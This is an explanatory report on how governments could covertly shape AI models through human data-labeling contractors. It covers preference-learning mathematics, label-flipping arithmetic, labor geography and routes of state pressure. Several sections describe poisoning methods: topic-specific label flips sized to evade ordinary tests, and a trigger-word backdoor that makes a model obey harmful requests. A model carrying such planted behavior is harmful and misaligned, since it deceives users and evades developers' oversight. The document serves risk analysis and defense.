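# Data labeling contractors as a route for states to influence AI models

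## How paid human judgments shape a language model

Large language models are computer programs that generate text, and companies build them in two broad phases. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word in a very large body of text. It can then continue a passage but answers questions badly. In post-training, the company building the model (the developer) trains it to act as an assistant, partly using data written or judged by paid people called labelers. Labeling companies such as Scale AI, Surge AI and Mercor recruit labelers, often in many countries at once, and sell their work to developers.

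Anyone who can tell labelers what to write or choose has some influence over what the model learns. A government could secretly give the labelers within its reach the same instruction to try to change how a foreign model treats a subject. Nobody has publicly documented a case, so the argument about the risk rests on experiments, arithmetic and comparable events. All of these depend on how one person's judgment gets into a model.

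### One item, from the screen to the model

The fullest public account of the process dates from 2022. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al.) describes how OpenAI made InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, with about 40 contractors hired through Upwork and Scale AI.

A labeler might be given a prompt like those OpenAI's customers sent, such as a request for five ideas for regaining enthusiasm for one's career. The labeler guesses what the customer wanted and writes a good answer, called a demonstration. The developer then trains the model to imitate the demonstration by adjusting the model's internal numbers so that each word of the answer becomes more probable, given the prompt and the words before it. The model is therefore trained to reproduce the labeler's facts, wording and slant. OpenAI's demonstration set covered about 13,000 prompts.

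In a different job, a labeler can see the same sort of prompt with between four and nine answers the model has already produced, and rank them. OpenAI split each ranking into pairs, so one ranking of nine answers gave 36 comparisons. A judgment of which answer is better is called a preference label. It is relative, so the preferred answer may still be poor. OpenAI gathered rankings for 33,000 prompts and used them to train a second model, the reward model, to score answers. In the last stage, the language model answered 31,000 prompts that had no human labels, the reward model scored the answers, and training made high-scoring answers more likely. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and it applies the labelers' preferences to answers that no labeler has read.

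Other developers set up the labeling task differently. For Meta's Llama 2, labelers wrote a prompt, chose between two answers and marked how strongly they preferred their choice, from "significantly better" down to "negligibly better/unsure", according to *Creativity Has Left the Chat* (2024).

### Turning comparisons into scores

Reward models usually rest on the Bradley–Terry formula, a statistical model of paired comparisons. It gives each answer a score $r$ and sets the probability that a judge prefers answer A to answer B at

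$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \sigma(r_A - r_B), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The formula's prediction depends only on the gap between the two scores. If A scores 1.35 and B scores 0.50, the gap is 0.85, and the formula predicts that 70% of judges will choose A.

Training adjusts the reward model's scores to fit the labelers' choices. The loss for each label is $-\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$, which is large when the labeler chose the answer that the model had scored lower. Suppose ten labelers compare answers A and B, and seven choose A. If A's score is 0.85 higher than B's, the model predicts a 70% chance that a labeler will choose A. Each vote for A then pushes the gap wider with a force of 0.3 (one minus the predicted 70%), and each vote for B pushes it narrower with a force of 0.7. Seven pushes of 0.3 balance three of 0.7, so the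 gap settles at 0.85.

If one of the seven who chose A deliberately marks the worse answer as better, the vote becomes six to four, the gap settles at 0.41, and the prediction for A drops to 60%. Changing one label in ten cuts the gap by half because a label that contradicts the model's prediction shifts the gap more than one that agrees with it.

Real datasets are less fragile than this toy example. They seldom hold ten votes on one pair, and the reward model learns from many similar pairs, so flipping one label among tens of thousands has almost no effect. As in the toy example, though, the share of flipped labels among *similar* items matters more than the share in the whole dataset.

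### What a flip does under RLHF and under DPO

The reinforcement learning stage then looks for a model $\pi$ that earns high scores without straying far from where it started. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook with a September 2026 revision, gives the objective as

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; y \sim \pi(y|x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(y|x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\big).$$

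Here $x$ is a prompt, $y$ an answer and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ the starting model. The second term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new model's answers have drifted from the starting model's, and $\beta$ sets how heavily that drift is penalized. The exact solution multiplies the starting probability of each answer by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales. If the starting model was equally likely to give A or B, and $\beta$ is 0.5, the honest seven-to-three vote produces a model that is 5.4 times as likely to give A as B. After the flip, it is 2.25 times as likely. A smaller $\beta$ would increase the difference.

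Direct preference optimization, or DPO, skips the separate reward model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) showed that the language model's own probabilities can play the part of a score, namely $\beta$ times the logarithm of how much more likely an answer has become since training began. Put this score into Bradley–Terry and the loss for one label, with chosen answer $y_c$ and rejected answer $y_r$, is

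$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_c|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_c|x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_r|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_r|x)}\right).$$

The loss falls as the chosen answer gains probability relative to the rejected one. A flipped vote swaps $y_c$ and $y_r$, so each training step on it makes the worse answer more likely and the better answer less likely. The step has more weight when the model already had the order right. In the running example, a flipped vote has a weight of 0.7, compared with 0.3 for an honest vote. In theory, the ten votes lead to the same final odds as under RLHF.

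Under DPO, the labeler's choice acts directly on the words of two fixed answers, whereas under RLHF it passes through the reward model and then through whatever answers the language model writes. In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, Rando and Tramèr (2023) expected this to make RLHF harder to corrupt than training on demonstrations, since a dishonest labeler neither writes nor grades the answers in the final stage. Their poisoning experiments, in which they deliberately corrupted training data, partly supported this.

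### Why honest labelers disagree

Honest labelers often disagree, so a deliberately flipped label may not stand out. Ouyang and colleagues (2022) reported that InstructGPT's labelers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, give or take 1.5 points. A separate group, hired without the screening test, agreed slightly more often, at 77.3%. *HREF* (2024), a test of how well models follow instructions, collected four judgments on each pair of answers from native English speakers with degrees and near-perfect approval ratings. It found an average agreement of 67.0%, with a range of 59.5% to 74.3% across eleven task categories. HREF used a leave-one-out measure, which compares each labeler with the others, so the two studies' numbers are not strictly comparable.

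The task is hard partly because the labeler did not write the customer's prompt and has to infer what the customer meant. The criteria also conflict. OpenAI told its labelers to put helpfulness first when producing training data, then to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. The two answers being compared are often nearly the same. *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (Bukharin, Hong and colleagues, 2024) also identifies personal bias and lack of training as problems. Lambert describes habits that develop unnoticed, such as preferring longer answers or answers that flatter the user.

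Ordinary disagreement among labelers can hide deliberate mislabeling. If every pair were equally hard, 72.6% agreement would mean that each labeler picks the generally favored answer about 84% of the time, so roughly one honest label in six would go against it. Bukharin and colleagues model a bad label by adding a term $\delta$ to the Bradley–Terry gap, $\sigma(r_A - r_B + \delta)$, where $\delta$ is zero for a sound label and strongly negative for one likely to come out wrong. The same term covers a tired labeler's mistakes and a malicious labeler's deliberate flips. A single label looks the same in either case, so only a pattern across many labels could distinguish them.

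### Rubrics and simulated workplaces

By 2026 labeling companies were selling much more than comparisons. A program can judge some answers without a human, by checking a sum against the known result or running code against tests. But as *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) notes, this works only for tasks with a verifiable right answer, which a legal memo or an advertising plan doesn't have.

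For such work developers use rubrics, which are written lists of criteria for grading answers to a task. Lambert reproduces one for a request to suggest five obscure artifacts for a museum exhibition. It has ten criteria, half of them hard rules (exactly five artifacts, each from a different culture and period) and half softer principles such as clarity. A model usually does the grading, marking each criterion as met or not. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a standard way to turn the marks into a reward:

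$$R = \frac{\sum_{w_k>0} w_k\, g_k + \sum_{w_k<0} |w_k|\,(1-g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|},$$

where $w_k$ is the weight of a criterion and $g_k$ is 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if not. Faults carry negative weights, and an answer earns those points by avoiding the fault. With weights of 5, 3 and −2, an answer that meets the first criterion, misses the second and avoids the fault scores 7 out of 10. The person who wrote the rubric never sees that answer, yet the rubric goes on to score every attempt the model makes at the task.

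A reinforcement learning environment simulates the workplace itself. According to Huxiu's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026) ("The ferocious AI data companies"), developers now order a task, an environment and a verifier together. In one of its examples, a boss leaves a one-line request for a meeting in Shanghai next week. The supplier builds a sealed copy of the workplace with a mailbox, a calendar and a booking system. The model can send messages there and see the consequences, and the supplier resets everything before the next attempt. A "sent" notice isn't enough to show that the model did the task correctly, because the email may have gone to the wrong person or lack its attachment. Experts therefore break the job into criteria, forty or fifty for some tasks and over a hundred for others.

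ifeng's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026) ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them"), a Chinese version of a report from The Verge and New York Magazine, describes the same trade from the workers' side. Teams of lawyers, bankers or consultants role-play a firm and produce a hundred or more files for it, in one case for an invented mining company weighing a move into data centers. Another team then looks for requests that defeat the model inside that world, and writes the rubrics and ideal answers to go with them.

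### How much of this machines now do

Language models have mostly replaced people in writing demonstrations. Lambert judges that strong models now write better answers than most people can supply at scale, except on some of the hardest reasoning problems. Tülu 3, an openly documented model, used about a million instruction examples, most of them synthetic.

Preference labels are a more mixed case. Lambert estimates that a human label costs a dollar or more, sometimes above ten, while a label from a leading model costs less than a cent. Academic studies find that AI labels perform about as well as human ones. Leading developers still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage, but their exact mix of human and AI labels is not public. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels are noisy but have little systematic bias, while AI labels are more consistent but more systematically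 biased. Coordinated labelers, who follow a shared hidden instruction, would break this rule by adding systematic bias to data that buyers value for having little of it.

Developers' documents show that people are still involved in training, but not how much they contribute. OpenAI names "human trainers and researchers" among the sources of data for GPT-5.6, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra EU AI Act Public Summary of Training Content* lists human-generated text alongside synthetic data. Anthropic says it trained Claude Fable 5 on a mix of public information from the internet, public and private datasets, and synthetic data. Its system card for Claude Opus 5 still has a section on crowd workers.

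Automatic checks have not replaced people either. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubric methods, reports that mixing checkable problems with rubric-graded open questions worked better than using either alone. Models can also draft rubrics, and Lambert provides prompts for this. Developers still pay people mainly for hard tasks, expert criteria, reference answers, and the ground truth used to check the automatic graders. As a result, fewer human judgments may go into each model's training, but a single rubric can influence far more of that training than a single comparison did.

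### What a labeler can touch, and what could change

A hostile labeler's options depend on the job. Three levels of access cover the cases.

| Level of access | What the person controls |
|---|---|
| Choosing | Which of the given answers wins |
| Writing | The text of prompts, demonstrations, rubrics or environments |
| Running | The platform or the instructions: who gets which task, what counts as a good answer, which labels reach the developer |

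Many labeling jobs combine choosing between answers and writing text. In the Anthropic dataset that Rando and Tramèr used, whoever wrote a prompt also ranked the two answers to it. They note that splitting this work between different people could make training more robust. People who run a labeling project have a different kind of influence. The developer and the labeling company agree on detailed instructions before work starts, and anyone who can change these afterwards can shift thousands of labels without the labelers knowing that anything is wrong.

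One possible effect is general degradation, which makes the model worse at every kind of task. Randomly flipped judgments do this by shrinking the score gaps everywhere. The degradation would show up in ordinary tests, and a government would gain little from it beyond harming a competitor.

A state might be more interested in steering a model on one topic, such as a territorial dispute. Labelers would work honestly except when that topic came up. The effect would then depend partly on the share of corrupted judgments among similar items. If 330 of InstructGPT's 33,000 ranked prompts had concerned one topic, corrupting the rankings for 33 of them would have affected a tenth of the prompts on that topic but only a thousandth of the dataset. A developer would see the change only by testing the model on that topic.

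The third possibility is behavior switched on by a trigger word or phrase. In Rando and Tramèr's design, the labeler adds a secret word to harmful prompts and then prefers the harmful answer, aiming for a model that obeys harmful requests when the word appears and behaves normally otherwise. Tests that never include the word would miss this behavior. To plant an invented word, a labeler must be able to write or edit prompts. A labeler who can only choose between answers could at most flip labels whenever some ordinary name appears in the prompts, which in practice is hard to distinguish from steering on a topic.

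## The companies that sell labels and where their workers live

A government can pressure people inside its borders far more easily than people abroad, so its influence over labels depends first on where labelers live. Nobody has published a complete count by country, but company statements, field studies and one unusually open dataset give a rough picture. Low-paid labeling is concentrated in Asia, Africa and Latin America, while the people who compare chatbot answers in English appear to live mostly in North America and Britain.

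### The main suppliers

According to Contrary Research's *Surge AI*, an investor-run company profile from August 2026, Surge AI has sold labels to OpenAI since 2021 and to Anthropic since 2022, as well as to Google, Meta, Microsoft and Mistral AI. Its customers also include the US Army and Air Force. Contrary Research says Surge has more than a million workers in 50 countries, hired through its subsidiary Data Annotation. AI Engineer, whose website profiles AI companies, attributes the million figure to a 2025 estimate by Surge's founder, Edwin Chen. Sacra's *Surge AI*, another investor profile, puts the number at about 50,000 expert contractors.

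The figures of one million and 50,000 workers probably measure different things. Surge had revenue of $1.2 billion in 2024. If all of it had gone to workers, a million of them would have averaged $1,200 each, equal to 48 hours of work at $25 an hour, the lowest rate that Data Annotation advertised in 2026. Fifty thousand workers would have averaged $24,000 each. The larger figure may include everyone who ever signed up or completed a task. Surge has said that most of its workers live in English-speaking countries in North America and Europe.

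The same caution applies to Mercor's numbers. Foody (2026), Mercor's chief executive, writes in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* that the company has more than five million experts in its network, but doesn't say where they live. Mercor's customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to 茄子 (2026), in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* ("The AI 'data factory' behind OpenAI and Anthropic"), a Chinese summary of reporting by The Information. Meta was also a customer until a security breach in March 2026 led it to pause the work. Mercor's revenue was $614 million in the first half of 2026, about 91% of it from companies that build general-purpose models. It pays roughly two-thirds of its revenue to contractors.

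That comes to about $410 million in six months, or $82 for each of five million people. Malone (2026), in *AI companies are paying white-collar experts to train LLMs*, reports that platforms such as Mercor offer specialists $100 an hour or more. At $100, the money would buy about 4.1 million hours, or six months of full-time work from about 3,900 people. Most of the network therefore did little or no paid work in that period. Mercor could call on all five million people, but a group's share of the labels depends on the much smaller number actually working.

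Scale AI runs two platforms, Outlier for language models and Remotasks for images. Contrary Research reports that OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and xAI ended their contracts with Scale after Meta bought 49% of the company in June 2025. NVIDIA has also bought preference labels from Scale. Scale had roughly a thousand employees in 2024, but the labelers on its platforms are independent contractors.

Turing and Handshake both began in recruitment. Turing matched companies with software engineers, and in 2022 OpenAI hired it to help train Codex, a code-writing model. It now has a worldwide pool of more than three million developers. Handshake started as a job site for students and entered labeling in 2025. It can reach 18 million students and alumni through 1,500 university partners, and Contrary Research says it concentrates on educated English speakers. As with Mercor, the totals for developers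 and for students and alumni are counts of possible recruits.

Appen, TELUS Digital and Sama come from business process outsourcing, an older trade in which companies handle office work such as customer service for other firms. Appen's workers helped train the Google model now named Gemini. *Big Tech sets unfair terms and conditions for AI data workers globally*, Silva's March 2026 study for the Dutch research group SOMO, reports that Google provided about 30% of Appen's revenue when it ended the contract in 2024. At least some of these Appen workers were in the United States and had won a raise from $10 to $14.50 an hour by organizing. TELUS Digital recruits labelers in Latin America and has told investors that losing a major contract is a serious risk.

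Sama has its headquarters in San Francisco and its labeling centers in Kenya and Uganda. It supplied moderators to Meta. Time magazine reported that its Kenyan staff also classified disturbing text for ChatGPT's systems for less than $2 an hour (cited in Pidoux, Tighanimine and colleagues, *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa*, 2025). iMerit is one of the vendors that Amazon recommends to its cloud customers. Toloka recruits African labelers to work remotely and has no offices in Africa.

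### The chain from developer to worker

Developers spread their orders across many suppliers. Using press reports, union statements and company publications, Silva identified at least 30 suppliers used by five technology companies: Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. Amazon used 18, while Google and Microsoft used 15 each. The count covers every kind of data work, including labeling for self-driving cars, but leaves out OpenAI and Anthropic, and Silva thinks it is probably incomplete. Twenty of the 30 suppliers have headquarters in the United States, but many recruit worldwide.

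Customers can change labeling suppliers quickly. Silva found suppliers that earned between 14% and 48% of their revenue from a single client. Google accounted for about a fifth of Scale's revenue before leaving in 2025. When a customer that large changes supplier, the mix of countries where its data is labeled can change too, so any record of where the workers live soon goes out of date.

In the shortest chain, a developer orders labels from a platform such as Outlier, and the platform pays the labeler directly. Microsoft's chain is longer because outside firms such as Appen and Clickworker supply the workers who use its internal task system, the Universal Human Relevance System. Other chains run through local delivery centers. *Making Data Work Count* (2023) describes an Indian company, under the pseudonym Data Futures, whose head office in Bangalore wins projects and passes them to six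 centers in smaller cities and towns.

The longest subcontracting chains in the published research are Chinese. *Global data empires* (Wu, Muldoon and Xia, 2025) describes small brokerage firms that take orders from large technology companies and subcontract them to cheaper regions. The technology companies agree to deal only with the broker and not ask who does the work. Below the brokers are middlemen called *chuan chuan*, or linkage brokers, who negotiate with the firms above them and pass the jobs to workshops in poorer cities. Each layer makes it harder to trace poor work to whoever did it.

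In such a chain, few people know both the customer and the worker. The labeling company's sales and project staff know which developer placed the order, while the platform or local center that recruits and pays the labelers knows who they are. A company that both sells to developers and recruits labelers, as Surge does through Data Annotation, can link a customer to its workers. A developer that buys through several layers may know only the name of its direct supplier.

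Workers often know little about the customer. Data Annotation's website doesn't mention Surge. *Invisible Workers, Visible Harms* (2026), a study for Germany's development agency, GIZ, drew on consultations with worker organizers, researchers and journalists. Participants from Africa said employers often don't tell labelers what the data is for or how the customer will use it. The African Content Moderators Union told Pidoux and colleagues that some outsourcing firms describe everything they do as call-center work. Their labelers may have contracts as "customer service representatives".

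The secrecy about customers is far from complete. When Pidoux and colleagues asked African workers where they had worked, 15 of the 68 who answered named Facebook or Meta, though most people doing that work had contracts with an outsourcing firm. Project instructions and the material being labeled can also reveal the customer. A labeler following a hidden instruction about one topic would need to recognize the topic but wouldn't need to know which developer the labels were for.

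### Two labor markets

GIZ describes the lower-paid market as a set of regional hubs. India, Pakistan and Bangladesh are the main ones in South Asia. India has a mature outsourcing industry and many English-speaking graduates. The Philippines, Indonesia, Vietnam and Malaysia have moved from call centers into labeling and content moderation. The African hubs are Kenya, Ghana, Nigeria and South Africa. In Latin America, economic crises have pushed skilled Venezuelans and Argentines onto labeling platforms. The workers are typically 20 to 35, and many have degrees. The work is still spreading. In September 2025, Uber began a pilot that lets drivers in 12 Indian cities earn money from digital tasks such as labeling.

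The evidence from Africa is broad but includes little about language models. Pidoux and colleagues identified 17 firms in the business, ten of which had active operations on the continent, across 43 of its 55 countries. They surveyed 81 workers, and nearly all who gave a location were in Kenya. Seventy-eight were content moderators, 18 of whom also labeled data, and the other three only labeled data. Most earned between $251 and $500 a month. The survey provides much evidence about how outsourcing firms treat their staff but little about who compares chatbot answers. But Koebler (2026) reports in *'AI Is African Intelligence'* that Kenyans do still train AI systems for low pay.

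*From Double to Triple Burden* (Mushro, 2025) identifies Venezuela, Colombia, Chile and Peru as the main sources of labelers in Latin America, working through Remotasks, Outlier, Appen and TELUS. This evidence is weak because the survey had 30 respondents, recruited partly by word of mouth, and Mushro is affiliated with Sapien AI, a labeling company.

The expert market pays far more. Data Annotation advertises $25 to $50 an hour for general work and $75 to $150 for engineers, lawyers, doctors and finance specialists. The workers include professionals facing layoffs, underemployed writers, people working a second job outside office hours, and recent graduates with advanced degrees, according to Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026). Much of the recruitment takes place in rich countries. Oxford Economics' *数据注释行业的经济影响* ("The economic impact of the data annotation industry") estimates that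 the industry contributed $5.7 billion to US economic output in 2024. In Europe, the privacy group noyb filed five complaints in October 2026 about Outlier's monitoring of its workers, according to Popular AI's *The people training AI say they're being surveilled* (2026). Scale AI rejects the allegations, but the complaints confirm that it has labelers in Europe.

Pay varies within countries as well as between them. India has software engineers who judge code and village centers where workers outline objects in photographs. The United States has doctors who earn $150 an hour. GIZ reports that American contractors earned about $15 an hour for work on ChatGPT, while Kenyans did similar work for the same company for under $2 an hour.

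Most people who do data work of all kinds, including images, transcription and moderation, probably live in the Global South, a loose term for the poorer countries of Africa, Latin America and Asia. GIZ and Silva both say that much of the labor is there, although neither gives a worldwide count. Spending would be distributed differently from workers, because one specialist paid $100 an hour costs as much as fifty workers paid $2 an hour.

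The claim is much weaker for the preference labels used to train leading chatbots in English. Surge, which sells comparisons of chatbot answers to most of the largest developers, says its workforce is mainly in North America and Europe. Silva reports that the GlobalLogic workers who improved Google's Gemini models were in the United States, and that the Covalen workers who did AI training for Meta were in Dublin.

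Developers also have a practical reason to want labelers who share their users' culture. In 2022 Surge rechecked GoEmotions, a Google dataset of Reddit posts that workers in India had labeled by emotion. It judged 30% of the labels to be badly wrong, often because the labelers had missed American slang or sarcasm. Surge sells a more expensive alternative to this kind of labeling, so it had an interest in finding errors.

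### NVIDIA's public record

The best direct evidence comes from HelpSteer3-Preference, a dataset that NVIDIA released in March 2025. Developers rarely name their suppliers or say where the labelers live, but NVIDIA did both. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes 40,476 comparisons of model answers, made by more than 6,400 labelers in 77 countries and regions.

Three to five labelers judged each pair of answers. They marked which answer was better, on a scale from "slightly" to "much" better, and explained the choice in a sentence or two. NVIDIA kept the three judgments that agreed best and averaged them. That works out to roughly 20 to 30 judgments per labeler across the dataset, not counting the items NVIDIA discarded.

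| Type of task | Supplier | Comparisons | Largest shares of labelers |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | Scale AI | 18,638 | US 57.3%, UK 16.9%, Canada 10.8% |
| Science, engineering and mathematics | Scale AI | 4,918 | US 58.9%, UK 17.0%, Canada 10.2% |
| Code | Scale AI | 8,857 | US 25.3%, India 19.9%, Egypt 15.4% |
| Languages other than English | Translated | 8,063 | China 12.9%, South Korea 7.1%, Taiwan 6.0% |

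The United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand together supplied 89% of the labelers on general tasks and 90% on science tasks, but only 36% on code tasks. India, Egypt, the Palestinian territories, Bangladesh, Argentina and Jordan together supplied almost half of the code labelers. In this dataset, the claim about the Global South therefore holds for programming but not for ordinary English questions. Kenya, which is prominent in reporting on AI labor, supplied 0.6% of the labelers on the foreign-language tasks and none on the others.

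The foreign-language tasks matter most for influence over a single topic. About 30% of these tasks were in Chinese, while 12.9% of the labelers lived in mainland China. If those labelers did an average amount of work, all of it in Chinese, they made about 43% of the Chinese-language judgments. The real figure could be higher or lower, because the published table counts people, not the labels each person made. Since a flipped label mainly affects similar items, a modest share of a workforce can supply a large share of the labels that matter for one language.

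The language a labeler works in only roughly indicates where they live. Russian made up 6% of the foreign-language tasks, but the table lists no labelers in Russia, so the supplier, Translated, must have found its Russian speakers in other countries.

Scale's labelers tended to say that one answer was clearly better, while Translated's more often chose "slightly better". Wang and colleagues suggest that Scale may have trained its workers to give firmer judgments, though they add that the foreign-language prompts may have been easier. If training was the cause, it would be a harmless example of how much the people running a project can influence its labels.

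One dataset can't represent the whole industry. NVIDIA began the labeling in August 2024, before Meta's investment drove several large customers away from Scale. It also required a relevant degree for the science tasks, work experience in software engineering for code, and fluency for the foreign languages. Another developer could have had a different mix of workers. Still, Wang and colleagues note that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were also hiring human specialists, directly or through vendors, and those developers would have wanted people with similar skills.

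### China's largely separate industry

China has its own labeling industry, and its government is closely involved. Wu and colleagues studied 11 sites between July 2019 and January 2024 and interviewed 192 people, including 102 labelers and their supervisors and 18 officials and staff of national AI institutions. They found that Chinese technology companies rarely send the work abroad. Companies on the east coast send it to poorer inland provinces such as Guizhou, Shanxi and Gansu, a practice Wu and colleagues call "inland-sourcing".

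Part of the reason is legal. Chinese rules restrict the export of data, and people in the industry told the researchers of "double walls" that keep Chinese data in and foreign data out. The government's 2023 rules on generative AI also require companies to write specific labeling guidelines, train their labelers and keep the data traceable. Officials also want jobs for regions that missed out on export factories. Sixth Tone's *Behind China’s AI Boom Are Computer Rooms Full of Rural Workers* describes labeling as a tool for reducing poverty.

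The typical workplace is a data labeling base, which a technology company sets up with a local government or another local body. It usually has 50 to 100 workers, who label only for that company. One base in Guizhou opened in 2018 in a settlement for families the government had relocated to lift them out of poverty. The local government waived three years' rent, paid subsidies and asked the company to give priority to disadvantaged women. It also paid for a secure room with surveillance equipment, where workers handle confidential data while staff at the company's headquarters watch for suspicious behavior. Base pay was 1,500 yuan a month, about $209, plus a bonus for output.

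Larger sites, which Wu and colleagues call data labeling factories, employ 500 to 1,000 people and serve several customers at once. One in Chongqing worked for Tencent, ByteDance, Didi and Huawei from four floors of a skyscraper that the local government lent it for free. Another, in Guizhou, relied entirely on vocational students doing internships. The brokerage firms have about 20 staff each.

The state's role has probably grown since the fieldwork ended. China issued national guidance on developing the labeling industry in 2025, according to University of Washington's *Friday Harbor周五港* (2026). *Benchmarking Chinese Commonsense Reasoning of LLMs* (2024) reports that all 30 labelers for one Chinese dataset worked in Changzhi, Shanxi, and earned 23.75 yuan an hour.

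This gives the Chinese government strong influence over labels that mostly go into Chinese models. The research doesn't record foreign developers buying from these bases, so control over them offers little direct access to a foreign model. For HelpSteer3, though, people in mainland China judged answers for an American company through Translated. Osawa reports in *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows* that Mercor is seeking Chinese developers as customers, so trade may also grow in the other direction.

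### The evidence country by country

The table rates the evidence on what kind of labeling people do in each place. A "good" rating means that a study gives numbers or reports extended fieldwork, but the total number of labelers may still be unknown.

| Country | Type of work on record | Quality of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| United States | General, science and code preference labels; work on Google's models | Good: percentages from Wang and colleagues, separate contracts from Silva |
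| United Kingdom and Canada | General and science preference labels | Good, but from one dataset |
| Ireland | AI training for Meta | Fair: news of a strike at one supplier, cited by Silva |
| India | Code preference labels; other labeling in small-town centers | Good: dataset percentages and a field study |
| Egypt | Code preference labels | Fair: 15.4% of code labelers in one dataset |
| Philippines | Content moderation; self-driving data; a few preference labels | Fair: press and labor research, plus small dataset shares |
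| Kenya | Content moderation; classifying harmful text; other labeling | Fair: the survey by Pidoux and colleagues reached mostly moderators |
| Venezuela, Colombia, Chile and Peru | Online platform tasks | Weak: Mushro surveyed 30 people |
| China, for Chinese developers | Images, text and language-model data | Good but aging: Wu and colleagues finished fieldwork in January 2024 |
| China, for foreign developers | Preference labels on foreign-language tasks, probably in Chinese | Fair: one dataset |

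The largest gaps are in what developers disclose. Amazon, Google and Meta refused in 2025 to say which labeling services they had used for their models, according to Silva. Without that information, outsiders can't link a particular model to a supplier, let alone to a country. The headline figures from Surge and Mercor also don't show how many people work in a given month, or how many of them judge answers instead of writing rubrics or testing software.

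Outside researchers have tried to fill the gaps. Cunyan Ma, a student at Brown University, built a public map linking technology companies to intermediaries and data workers. Most of what people know about these workers comes from anecdotal reports, Ma says in Brown University's *Brown student maps the hidden global labor powering AI* (2026). Such reports are better evidence that a kind of work exists in a country than of how much of it there is.

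Some of the missing numbers could be published without naming any workers. HelpSteer3 gives percentages for each country and type of task, and the suppliers must have held the underlying records. The most useful addition for judging influence over one topic would be each country's share of labels, by language and subject.

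## How a government could reach labelers

A government with many labelers on its territory still needs a way to direct them or change what they produce. It could pressure a domestic labeling company, buy influence over one, recruit people who already do the work, place its own people under false names, or break into a supplier's computers. Some of these routes would affect only one person's choices between answers, while others could change the instructions for a whole project. They also differ in how many people must know about the operation, any of whom might reveal it. There is no public case of a government altering labels, so the closest real events are thefts, frauds and business deals with other aims.

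### Pressure on a company at home

An official can visit the manager of a labeling company or local center and ask for help. The manager controls the project's guidance and deliveries, so only the official and one or two managers would have to know about the request. But if the manager openly told the labelers to pick the worse answers, the whole team would know.

China has the clearest legal basis for asking a labeling company to falsify its labels. The US Department of Homeland Security reads China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 as requiring every Chinese company to assist the state. *Report AI Company DeepSeek Funnels American User Data to Red China* (2025), an article in the partisan American outlet The Federalist, quotes the department in a discussion of user data. Handing over data is a smaller demand than falsifying labels, and no public evidence shows officials using the law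 to influence labeling.

A foreign company that opens a center in China puts its staff within reach of the same officials. One example is Sapien, which began in Canada and is based in San Francisco. Feng (2025), a reporter for the US broadcaster NPR, visited its office in northeastern China and found about 60 employees labeling maps of Chinese streets. Mislabeled maps might harm a self-driving car, but they wouldn't change the opinions a chatbot expresses.

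The closest thing to state direction of labelers is a public document, China's national standard for labeling the data that trains generative AI. The country's computer emergency response center helped draft it. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) translated the draft under the title *Cybersecurity Technology*. The draft sets requirements for labeling rules and for labelers. In a note to the translation, CSET explains that "safety" in the draft includes censoring content that criticizes Communist Party rule or shows China in an unflattering light.

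China issued the final version of the standard in April 2025, and it took effect that November. The State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity technology* (2025) lists it as recommended, so it isn't compulsory in itself. But a related standard, also translated by CSET, refers readers to it for labeling. The related standard covers AI services that can shape public opinion and supports their official registration, so developers have a practical reason to follow both. In June 2026 China's National Data Administration also called for experts to take a larger part in labeling, including writing example answers, according to Novaknown's *China’s Professionals Are Moonlighting for Their Replacements* (2026).

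These rules differ from covert poisoning because the developer knows about them. A labeler who marks down an answer for criticizing the Party is following the project's instructions, whereas in covert poisoning the developer unknowingly receives data that differs from what it paid for. The rules show that Chinese officials see labeling as a way to control what models write, but they aren't evidence of any attempt to influence foreign models.

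The main American proposal for closing this route comes from Hovde (2025), in *Foreign influence risks in the AI data annotation sector*, a white paper from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation. Hovde wants the Commerce Department to use its existing powers over information and communications technology and services, which let it block purchases from suppliers controlled by a foreign adversary. The department would watch for labeling companies under such control, especially where their data trains models for industry, critical infrastructure or national security. This would cover a Chinese-controlled supplier, but probably not one such as Translated, a non-Chinese company that found labelers in mainland China for NVIDIA.

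### Owning a supplier or buying a lot from it

A government that owns a labeling contractor can appoint its managers, which gives it the same control over a project without needing a law to force anyone. Again, only a few people need to know. The best precedent is Crypto AG, a Swiss maker of cipher machines. The CIA and West German intelligence secretly owned the company from 1970 and used it to sell weakened machines to other governments. Many customers kept buying for decades.

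A government that openly bought a labeling supplier would probably drive away customers, as Meta's investment in Scale AI did. Google planned to leave Scale because rival developers feared that their strategy and technical plans would leak to Meta, according to Reuters reporting cited in Buteau's *The Human Data Supply Chain Behind Frontier AI*. These customers were worried about leaks rather than spoiled labels, but Scale still lost much of its access to the models of Meta's rivals.

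In China, too, developers reportedly invest in their suppliers. Huxiu reports that Alibaba was said to be leading a funding round of about $300 million for UniPat, a data company less than a year old, with Tencent taking part. Nothing in the report suggests that the government was behind the investment.

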